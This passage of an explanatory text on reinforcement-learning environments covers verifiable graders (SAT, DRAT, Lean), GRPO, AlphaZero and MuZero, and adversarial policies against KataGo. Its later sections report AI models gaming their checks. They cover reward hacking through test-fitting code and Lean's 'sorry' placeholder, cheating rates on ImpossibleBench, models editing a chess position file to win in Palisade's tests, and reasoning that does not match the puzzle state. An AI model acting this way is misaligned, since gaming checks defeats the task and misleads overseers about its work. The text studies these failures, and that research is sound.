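$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

A set of values satisfies the formula if it makes at least one item in every clause true. Suppose the agent submits true, true, false. The first clause holds because $x_1$ is true, the second because $x_2$ is true, and the third because $x_3$ is false, so the reward is 1. If the agent instead submits true, false, true, the first two clauses still hold. The third requires $x_1$ or $x_3$ to be false, but both are true, so the reward is 0.

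The whole grader fits in a few lines. Here 2 stands for $x_2$ and −2 for its negation, as in the standard file format for SAT problems:

```python
formula = [[1, -2], [2, 3], [-1, -3]]

def reward(values):                      # e.g. {1: True, 2: True, 3: False}
    for clause in formula:
        if not any(values[abs(n)] == (n > 0) for n in clause):
            return 0
    return 1
```

Two of the eight possible sets of values for the three variables satisfy this formula: (true, true, false) and (false, false, true). An agent that guesses at random therefore earns a reward a quarter of the time.

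The checker reads the formula once, so its running time grows in proportion to the formula's length. Finding satisfying values can take far longer, because each extra variable doubles the number of possible combinations. A formula with 100 variables has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ combinations. Programs called *SAT solvers* avoid trying most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. SAT is *NP-complete*, so such a method would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions a program can check quickly.

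How hard a formula is to solve depends on more than its size. Kurin, Whiteson and colleagues (2019), in *Can Q-Learning with Graph Networks Learn a Generalizable Branching Heuristic*, note that solvers can handle hundreds of thousands of variables. Random formulas with three variables per clause and about 4.3 clauses per variable are hard at much smaller sizes. On satisfiable formulas of this type, the solver MiniSat needed a median of 38 decisions with 50 variables and 218 clauses, and 62,192 with 250 variables and 1,065 clauses. The checker's work grew only about fivefold between the two sizes, while the number of decisions the solver needed grew about 1,600-fold.

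### Proving that there is no solution

A set of values that satisfies a formula proves that the formula has a solution, but no single set of values can prove that it has none, so an agent that just answers "unsatisfiable" gives the checker nothing to check.

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) gives an example of both cases. The problem is whether the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. In the formula, $x_i$ is true if the number $i$ goes in the first part, and each triple adds two clauses, one that prevents its three variables from all being true and one that prevents them from all being false. For $n = 7824$ a solution exists, and a computer can check it in a second. For $n = 7825$ there is no solution,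 and showing this took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

That proof is in a format called DRAT, which *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) describes. A DRAT proof is a list of clauses to add to the formula or delete from it. Each addition must preserve satisfiability, meaning that if the formula had a solution before, it must still have one afterwards. The proof ends by adding the *empty clause*, which contains no items and so can never be true. If every step was sound, the original formula had no solution.

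The example formula becomes unsatisfiable with two more clauses, $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$ and $(x_1 \lor \lnot x_3)$, which rule out its two solutions. The proof needs two lines:

```
-1 0
0
```

The 0 marks the end of each line, so the first line adds the clause $\lnot x_1$. To test it, the checker assumes $x_1$ is true. The third clause then forces $x_3$ to be false, and the fourth forces $x_2$ to be false, so $(x_2 \lor x_3)$ is false. This is a contradiction, so the checker accepts $\lnot x_1$. The second line is the empty clause. With $x_1$ false, the first clause forces $x_2$ to be false and the fifth forces $x_3$ to be false, so $(x_2 \lor x_3)$ is false again. The checker only follows forced assignments, so it never has to search.

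DRAT also allows some clauses that don't follow from the formula. The checker takes the first item $l$ of the new clause $C$, finds every existing clause $D$ that contains $\lnot l$, and runs the test above on $C$ combined with the rest of $D$. If every combination passes, adding $C$ cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Deletions save the checker time and need no test, since removing a clause never makes a formula harder to satisfy.

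Checking a proof takes time polynomial in its length, but the proof may be enormous. The proof checker is also more complicated than the short program that tests a set of values, and it might contain mistakes. The 2016 paper *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* therefore splits the job between two checkers. A fast, uncertified checker goes through the proof and writes an improved version with hints, in a format called LRAT. A second checker, which its developers have formally proved correct, then checks the improved version. A mistake in the first checker does no harm if the second catches it. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking an LRAT proof is now faster than solving the formula.

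### Outside the solver or inside it

Someone who wants to train an agent on satisfiability can have it submit finished answers or have it make choices inside a solver.

In *SATURN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a formula, reasons in text, and submits a value for every variable. The reward is 1 if the values satisfy the formula, 0 if they don't, and −1 if the answer isn't in the required format. All the generated formulas have a solution, so the model never has to prove that none exists. Once the model gets enough problems right on the first try, training moves on to harder ones.

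The training problems had only five variables, which can take 32 sets of values. A random set satisfies a random three-variable clause with probability 7/8, so a blind guess should satisfy five such clauses about half the time and 13 about 18% of the time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 36.7% on the five-clause problems, worse than guessing, and reached 70.3% after two rounds. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 53.9% to 89.5% on the 13-clause problems. The checker gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful deduction, so these figures alone do not show how much the models learned to reason.

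Results on harder problems and other subjects are better evidence. The larger model solved 64.2% of unseen, harder formulas within three tries, up from 36.1%. Its average over five sets of benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming rose from 61.7 to 63.4, and the smaller model's rose from 43.4 to 48.2. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to other subjects, but unevenly. The larger model's score on one mathematics competition fell slightly, and a third round of training lowered the smaller model's average to 46.9. Liu and colleagues suggest that gains levelled off partly because logic puzzles supply no mathematical knowledge.

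Kurin and colleagues put their agent inside MiniSat. The solver repeatedly picks a variable, gives it a value, and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the same mistake, then backs up. The agent takes over the choice of variable and value. It observes the unassigned variables and the clauses not yet satisfied, and its action is to set one variable to true or false. It receives a small penalty at every step until the episode ends, when MiniSat has found a solution or shown that there is none.

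A bad agent can slow the solver but can't make its answers wrong, because MiniSat still does the logical reasoning. The trained agent needed a third to a half as many decisions as MiniSat's own rule. Although it had trained only on satisfiable formulas, it also helped with unsatisfiable ones, probably because both require the solver to discard hopeless possibilities quickly.

The reward depends on the number of decisions, but users care about running time, and running a neural network before every decision adds to it. Kurin and colleagues found that handing control back to MiniSat after the first few decisions kept some of the benefit and avoided most of the added computing time. They reported shorter running times on larger problems, but said the method needed more work before it could help modern industrial solvers.

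Shminke's *gym-saturation* (2023) does something similar for theorem provers, which handle statements about objects and their relations as well as true-or-false variables. To prove a statement, the prover assumes its negation and derives new clauses until it finds a contradiction. The agent chooses which clause to work on next, through the same `reset` and `step` calls as any Gymnasium environment. The reward is 1 at the step that produces the contradiction and 0 at all others. If the list of clauses grows too long, the environment truncates the episode and gives no reward. Speed is a problem here too, because the prover Vampire can generate a clause about every 60 microseconds, whereas the network that turned clauses into numbers for the agent took about 2 milliseconds for each.

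### Scoring a group of attempts

An attempt that earns 0 contributes nothing to the plain policy gradient. Language-model developers often use a variant from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) called *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

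Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The score $A_i$ replaces the return in the policy gradient.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at the three-clause formula and two succeed, which is what blind guessing would produce on average. The mean reward is 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so each success scores

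$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73$$

and each failure scores $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update makes the two successes more probable and the six failures less probable. Every fragment of text in an attempt gets the attempt's score, so a mistaken step in a successful attempt is reinforced along with the good ones.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every score is 0. The same happens if all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these *silent groups*. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a silent group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

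| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 8 attempts all agree | Chance that 64 attempts all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 25% | 10% | Almost 0 |
| 70% | 6% | Almost 0 |

Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. The computer time spent on those groups would produce no learning from the reward. (Many versions of GRPO also include a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, which can still change the model when the scores are all zero.)

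The table helps to explain the pass rates that environment builders want. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed for Epoch AI asked for a minimum of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a group of eight attempts would usually contain no successes, while a group of 64 would usually contain at least one. A problem that no attempt solves might also be impossible, so one founder wanted a person to have solved it independently first. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the 0% tasks may become learnable as the model improves.

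Interviewees also mentioned dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The model probably has less left to learn from the task by then, and the computer time is better spent on a harder one. Silent groups are rare at that pass rate, so they can't be the reason. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automates the adjustment of task difficulty. When the success rate on a task leaves the range from 20% to 80%, a language model rewrites the task to make it easier or harder. The system keeps the new version only if the measured success rate moves in the right direction and stays within bounds.

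Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the update from one group is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the averages of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the successful and failed attempts. Without the division, $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma^2$. An even split then counts 2.3 times as much as one success in eight, compared with 1.5 times under GRPO. So the division gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy problems. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes it to avoid that bias, but Lambert points out that this also reduces the weight of hard problems with a few correct attempts, which may be the most valuable ones. Another variant, DAPO, keeps the division and discards silent groups.

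### What DeepSeek gained from rule-based rewards

The company DeepSeek used GRPO with automatic checks to train the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This is an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For competition programming problems, a compiler and a set of tests checked the code. The model received a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

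DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model to judge the reasoning because it had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. A program that compares two numbers stays the same throughout training, however many answers the agent tries.

The first version, R1-Zero, began from a model trained to predict text, with no further training on worked examples of reasoning. At each step it received 32 questions and made 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other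 approaches, although it was rewarded only for the final answer and the format.

The starting score of 15.6% matters as much as the final one, because it means the original model could already solve some of these problems and the checker had correct answers to reward. DeepSeek says that the model's training text contained a large amount of mathematics and code, including some answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that simple rewards can greatly strengthen abilities a model already has in some form, but not that they can create abilities it lacks entirely.

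R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was hard to read. The accuracy reward did not discourage this. When DeepSeek added a reward for using one language consistently, the text became more readable and performance fell slightly. DeepSeek trained the final R1 model with both automatic checks and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The method worked less well where checking was slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took a long time, and it reported no huge improvement over its previous model on those tasks.

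R1's scores were at the frontier in January 2025. By 2026, mathematics and coding were the most common kinds of training task, according to a researcher whom Barber and Denain interviewed, but builders were moving towards longer coding jobs and office work. One interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking as a category, and another said mathematics tasks were easy to make but transferred less well to other abilities. Wang and colleagues still got substantial gains from coding problems, with a system that raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the coding part of the LiveBench benchmark from 31.3% to 43.2%.

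### What passing a check establishes

Checking that a set of values satisfies a SAT formula proves that the formula has a solution. Other graders provide less certainty, or provide it about a narrower claim than people assume.

An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so a derivation with two mistakes that cancel out earns the same reward as a correct one. A *unit test* runs code on a particular input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose a function should return the absolute value of a number, and the tests expect 3 for the input 3 and 4 for the input −4. A program that returns 4 for −4 and otherwise returns its input unchanged passes both tests but fails on −5. More tests would catch this program, but no finite set of tests covers every input.

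A *proof assistant*, such as Coq or Lean, is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Mathematicians have used proof assistants to check arguments too long to check reliably by hand, such as Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack balls. A proof assistant used as a grader needs a formal statement of the theorem but no model proof to compare with, so it can accept a correct proof that takes an unexpected route.

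| Grader | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SAT checker | These values satisfy this formula | Whether the formula describes the intended problem |
| DRAT checker | This formula has no solution | The same |
| Answer matcher | The final answer equals the stored one | Whether the reasoning was sound, and whether the stored answer is right |
| Unit tests | The code gave the expected outputs on these inputs | Other inputs, and the quality of the code |
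| Proof assistant | This formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what its author meant |

When none of these can grade a task, such as writing an essay, developers use human reviewers or other AI models that follow written criteria.

### How checkers fail

A checker can mark correct answers wrong. An answer matcher whose stored answer is "1/2" may reject "0.5". In *SATURN*, a satisfying set of values written outside the required box scores −1, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer inside it.

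If such errors strike at random, they mostly slow learning down. Suppose that the agent is right with probability $p$, and that the checker rejects a share $m$ of the correct answers and accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The average reward is

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + (1-m-f)\,p$$

With $m = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$, the reward rises with $p$ 0.6 times as fast as it would under a perfect checker. The plain policy gradient shrinks by the same factor but still points, on average, towards giving correct answers more often.

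A checker's errors are more serious when they depend on what the agent does, because the agent can learn to cause them. For example, if seven attempts at a hard programming task fail and an eighth passes by returning the expected outputs for the tested inputs, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The exploit's normalized score is then about +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Honest solutions would lower that score, but harder tasks produce fewer of them.

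*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often language models take such shortcuts. Its coding tasks are impossible to complete honestly, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate. Leading models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. The benchmark doesn't measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, which they can pass honestly. Barber and Denain report that models had become better at not hacking rewards over the previous year, but their interviewees still ranked reward hacking among their main concerns. One interviewee described models that looked up the solution online or found it in later versions of the same code, which the builders had left accessible. In these cases, the tests may be good and the submitted code correct even though the model hasn't done the task.

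AI models can write poor tests. Before training, the test-writing model in *RLAnything* produced tests with an accuracy of 27.8% on LiveBench, and those tests scored 19.6% at identifying whether code was correct. Training raised the figures to 78.9% and 48.5%. So mostly accurate tests may still be weak at telling good programs from bad ones.

A checker can err by applying its rule incorrectly or by using the wrong rule. DRAT-trim, the program Heule describes, departs from the definition of a DRAT proof by ignoring instructions to delete clauses with only one item. This makes the program faster, but it can turn a valid proof into an invalid one or the reverse, so DRAT-trim prints a warning. Running a second checker can reveal the first kind of error, and using a checker that has been formally proved correct can rule it out.

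Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing part of a proof. A file containing it produces a warning, not an error. If a training program gives a reward whenever Lean reports no errors, an agent can earn the reward by using `sorry` without proving anything. Lean works correctly here, but the rule that turns its output into a reward is wrong. Rejecting any proof that uses `sorry` fixes the rule.

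The formal statement can also be wrong. If a problem asks for a proof that there are positive whole numbers with some property, but the formal version leaves out the word "positive", a one-line proof will pass whenever zero has the property. Similarly, if the formula for the Pythagorean triples left out the clauses for 3, 4 and 5, an agent could put all three numbers in the same part and still receive a reward of 1. An extra clause could make a solvable problem unsatisfiable. Even a formally proved checker would then accept the proof that no solution exists, because it checks the formula it receives. Someone still has to compare that formula with the original question.

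## What does a board game provide?

The rules of a board game are as exact as a SAT checker, but an episode lasts longer. With the checker, it ends after a single answer. In a board game, the agent has to make many moves to reach a result, and an opponent replies to each one. The reward usually comes only at the end, and a draw in chess counts as 0.

A win also proves less than a satisfied formula does. It shows only that these moves beat this opponent in this game, and a different opponent might have exploited their weaknesses. This limitation matters a great deal for programs that learn by playing against themselves.

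### What the rules supply

The program that applies the rules determines which moves are legal, which position follows a move, when the game ends and who has won. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with one algorithm. In Go, its network chooses among 362 actions, one for each point on the board plus a pass. In chess, it chooses among 4,672, each a starting square combined with a type of movement. Most of these are illegal in any position, so AlphaZero sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest.

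The arrangement of pieces on the board isn't always a complete state. Whether a chess player may castle depends on earlier moves, and a game is drawn if a position occurs three times or if 50 moves pass without progress. AlphaZero's input therefore includes castling rights, a repetition count and a count of moves without progress. Without them, the network could receive the same input for two situations with different futures.

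### Crediting one result to many moves

The plain policy gradient gives every action in an episode the same credit. If an agent plays 39 good moves and one blunder and then loses, the update makes all 40 less likely. Good moves lead to wins more often than blunders do, so the average update favors them over enough games, but this can take a very large number of games.

A *value function* helps assign credit to individual moves by predicting the final result from each position. To train one, a programmer labels every position in a finished game with that game's result, $z$, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its predictions. The squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average result. If 100 games pass through a position and the agent wins 70 and loses 30, the best prediction is $(70 - 30)/100 = 0.4$. Suppose the agent then makes a move that leads to positions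 with an average result of −0.8. The reward for that move is still 0, but the drop from 0.4 to −0.8 shows that the move was a mistake.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero starts with random parameters and no example games. For any position $s$, its network returns a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$, which estimates the final result.

Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations with a *Monte Carlo tree search*. In training it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation walks down the tree of positions explored so far, and at every position it takes the move with the highest score:

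$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move $a$ from position $s$. $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from $s$. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages of the moves that led there.

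Suppose that $c = 1.25$, that values run from 0 to 1, and that the search has tried two moves 100 times in all. Move A has a probability of 0.6, an average value of 0.50 and 79 visits. Move B has a probability of 0.4, an average value of 0.40 and 21 visits. Their scores are

$$0.50 + 1.25 \times 0.6 \times \tfrac{10}{80} \approx 0.59 \qquad 0.40 + 1.25 \times 0.4 \times \tfrac{10}{22} \approx 0.63$$

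A looks better so far, but the search tries B next because it has examined B less. If B keeps giving poor results, the search will end up visiting it less often than A.

After 800 simulations the counts might be 600 for A and 200 for B. AlphaZero turns them into new probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (0.75, 0.25)$, and picks its move from these. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules give the result $z$. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

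$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

for positions from the finished games. The squared term moves the value towards the actual result. If $v$ was 0.2 and the player won, the error is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The middle term moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, so the probability of A rises from 0.6 towards 0.75. The last term, whose weight $\lambda$ the programmer sets, keeps the parameters small. The updated network plays the next games.

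The game's result therefore affects the policy indirectly. It is used to train the value estimates, which guide the search, and the policy learns to match the probabilities that the search produces. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games and trained on about 2.9 billion sampled positions, or roughly 65 for each game result.

This method relies on copying the environment with little computation. The program runs its simulations on a private copy of the board, and only the move it chooses counts in the real game. A human reviewer can't be copied, so a program can't test 800 answers this way before submitting one.

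Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against leading programs. It won 28 and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. Against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program that had trained for three days, it won 60 and lost 40.

### What MuZero changes

During its search, AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which uses a neural network for all three tasks instead. MuZero turns the observed position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, the network predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. It also predicts move probabilities and a value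 from each hidden state, so the search can proceed much as it does in AlphaZero.

MuZero trains its model by feeding it five moves from a stretch of a real game and comparing the model's predictions with what happened and with the search results. The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and moves, so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues say it did so without knowledge of the rules. That is true of its lookahead, but the real environment still provided the legal moves in the current position and, at the end of the game, the result.

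A learned model is most reliable in situations like those in its training data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's predictions with the true rewards in two small control tasks and the video game Breakout. The predictions became less accurate the further a policy departed from the one that had collected the data. MuZero's search partly compensates, because the network's move probabilities steer it towards familiar actions, but this also limits how much planning can improve on the policy. The paper did not test board games. In Go, MuZero's play kept improving when it searched for up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training.

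### When the opponent is a copy of the agent

The opponent is part of the agent's environment, so the environment's probabilities $\mu$ contain a factor $\pi_\phi(b \mid s')$, the probability that an opponent with parameters $\phi$ plays the move $b$ in the position $s'$ that the agent's move created.

With a fixed opponent, such as Pachi in the original Gym, $\phi$ never changes, and the environment is as stable as a SAT checker. In self-play, $\phi$ equals $\theta$. The derivation of the policy gradient required $\mu$ not to contain $\theta$, so a programmer who uses it in self-play must treat the opponent as a frozen copy when computing each update. The update is correct for that copy, but the next games are against a different one. The agent therefore trains in a series of environments, each of which depends on what it learned before.

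An agent in one of these environments can keep beating its previous policy without making progress overall. Suppose an agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors plays against a copy of itself. The best response is paper. Once both copies play paper, the best response is scissors, and once both play scissors, it is rock again. After three changes, the agent is back where it began.

The average reward also stops measuring skill, because two equal players win equally often whether they are beginners or champions. To track AlphaZero's progress, Silver and colleagues had to rate it in games against other programs.

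A practical advantage of self-play is that a copy is always a well-matched opponent, whereas a beginner who plays only champions loses every game and gets no useful signal. If two equal players play eight games without draws, the chance that one of them wins all eight is under 1%. Groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, which waste training on formal tasks, would therefore be rare.

One could also count both players as part of the agent. The environment would then contain only the rules and would never change. But there would be no single reward to maximise, since every +1 for one player is a −1 for the other. A sensible goal is instead a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach one, and no opponent could exploit the resulting policy. Practical self-play has no such guarantee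 in games where strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, although some researchers have argued that such cycles fade in games like Go as players become stronger.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that argument on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained another agent, the *adversary*, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent was therefore a fixed environment again, and the adversary could earn its reward with any strategy that beat this one opponent.

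The adversary could make only legal moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the network's parameters. Since an untrained agent would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, training began with earlier, weaker versions and gradually moved to stronger ones that searched more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It left scattered stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. The game ended when both players passed, and under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, KataGo lost the territory because of the stray stones. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

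The researchers repeated the training against the defended program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes how the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo has many chances to save this ring but does not detect the threat. Its estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

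This *cyclic* adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary is weak enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so the rock-paper-scissors pattern occurs even with a superhuman player. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's method from game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help.

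KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from hand-written cyclic positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked the resulting networks and tried two further defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's convolutional network was to blame. New cyclic adversaries beat all of them:

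| Program | Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic positions in training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo variant | Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
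| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 2022 results are from Wang and colleagues, and the 27% is from *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. Tseng and colleagues report the rest. They also found a "gift" attack that involves no ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 search steps, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

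Each defence increased the compute needed for a successful attack, and stopping a known adversary took little compute. But the training that stopped one version of the cyclic attack often failed against another with a slightly different arrangement of stones, even though people find the two about equally easy to counter.

KataGo had exact rules and an exact reward, but Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, and any training run visits a tiny fraction of them. The reward can correct a policy only in the games it plays. In other positions, the policy depends on how well the network generalises. KataGo's network usually generalises very well, but occasionally it doesn't generalise at all. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because an agent that only plays its equal may never have reason to explore unusual positions. They infer this by elimination, since changing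 the type of network didn't remove the weakness, but they acknowledge that the cause could also be deep learning more generally.

One suggested remedy is to train an agent against varied opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MAESTRO that chooses the opponent and the rest of the environment together, because an opponent may expose a weakness only in some settings.

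### Training language models on games

AlphaZero's algorithm works for three games, but what it learns in one is of little use in another. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Language models start with much broader abilities, so researchers hope that practice at games will improve the models' reasoning in general.

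*SPIRAL* (2025) argues that self-play on zero-sum games improves a language model's reasoning. The model plays text games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Its opponent gets harder to beat as the model improves, and nobody has to write new problems. But the rules of a game score only the moves, so a claim about reasoning needs evidence from tasks outside the game. *SATURN* gives this kind of evidence for logic puzzles, since training on them was followed by modest and uneven gains in mathematics and science.

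Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give reasons for caution in *RAGEN*. They trained small language models on a gambling task, a simulated shopping website and two puzzles, Sokoban and Frozen Lake. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get one permanently stuck. In Frozen Lake, it crosses ice and may slip in an unintended direction. None of these tasks has an opponent, but all except the gambling task require a series of actions.

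The models improved at first on the gambling task and Sokoban, then collapsed. In the gambling task, their reasoning was varied early on but later repeated the same stock phrases. The rewards from repeated attempts often stopped varying before a collapse, which served as a warning sign. In one Frozen Lake run, this spread fell sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. Training only on the starting positions with the most varied results helped. With one algorithm, keeping the top 75% of positions delayed the collapse in Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it.

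Although the required format had a place for reasoning, models often went back to choosing actions directly when reasoning brought no extra reward. When the reward depended only on success, some wrote reasoning that did not match the actual state of the puzzle. A model can evidently get better at a game while its explanations get worse, so a higher win rate is poor evidence that it has learned to reason.

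### When the board is a file

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, told language models to win against a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that stored the game. In some games, some reasoning models stopped playing normally and edited the file that held the position to give themselves a winning one. How often they did this varied between models. Some older models without the same training in reasoning tended to try it only after a hint that normal play would fail.

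These were tests of finished models, so the models received no reward and learned nothing from the games. The tests still show how far an environment can extend beyond the rules of a game. AlphaZero's outputs all stand for chess moves, and the program removes the illegal ones, so it cannot simply put a new queen on an empty square. The models in Palisade's test could run commands on the computer, so their environment was the whole machine, including the chess program and the file.

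*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) later found similar behaviour well beyond chess when it tested models from all the leading AI companies on tasks that they could exploit in unintended ways. Reinforcement learning for reasoning and letting a model reason for longer both substantially increased the rate of exploits, and standard countermeasures applied when the models were used did not eliminate them. On most of the tasks, at least one model rarely used exploits, so the behaviour was not inevitable. The researchers had no access to the companies' training environments, so they could not tell how much of the behaviour came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces.

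## What does a realistic simulator provide?

A simulated robot hand is a program that calculates how a physical hand would move, and its designers want the agent to learn something that also works on the physical one. We therefore have to ask whether a simulator's transitions match those of the thing it imitates. This question doesn't arise for SAT checkers or board games. Go on a computer, for example, is real Go, because the game consists entirely of its rules.

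The transitions are also all that a simulator supplies. A physics engine can calculate where a dropped cube will land, but nothing in the laws of motion makes dropping it a mistake. The designers have to add a grader, and their choice depends partly on what kind of simulator they have:

| Simulator | What produces the next state | What it imitates | Typical grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | Equations of motion | A robot and the objects it touches | Code that measures progress towards a goal |
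| Copy of software or a website | Ordinary program code and a database | An online shop or an office program | Code that inspects the final answer or database |
| Learned world model | A neural network trained on recorded transitions | Whatever produced the recordings | Often the same network |
| Simulated user | A language model playing a person | A customer or client | Code that checks the outcome, or a model's ratings |

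AI Engineer's *RL Environments and Simulators* recommends distinguishing three claims: the simulator follows its specification, the agent performs well in the simulator, and the specification represents the work people want done. A high score supports only the claim about the agent's performance.

### A robot hand that trained in a physics engine

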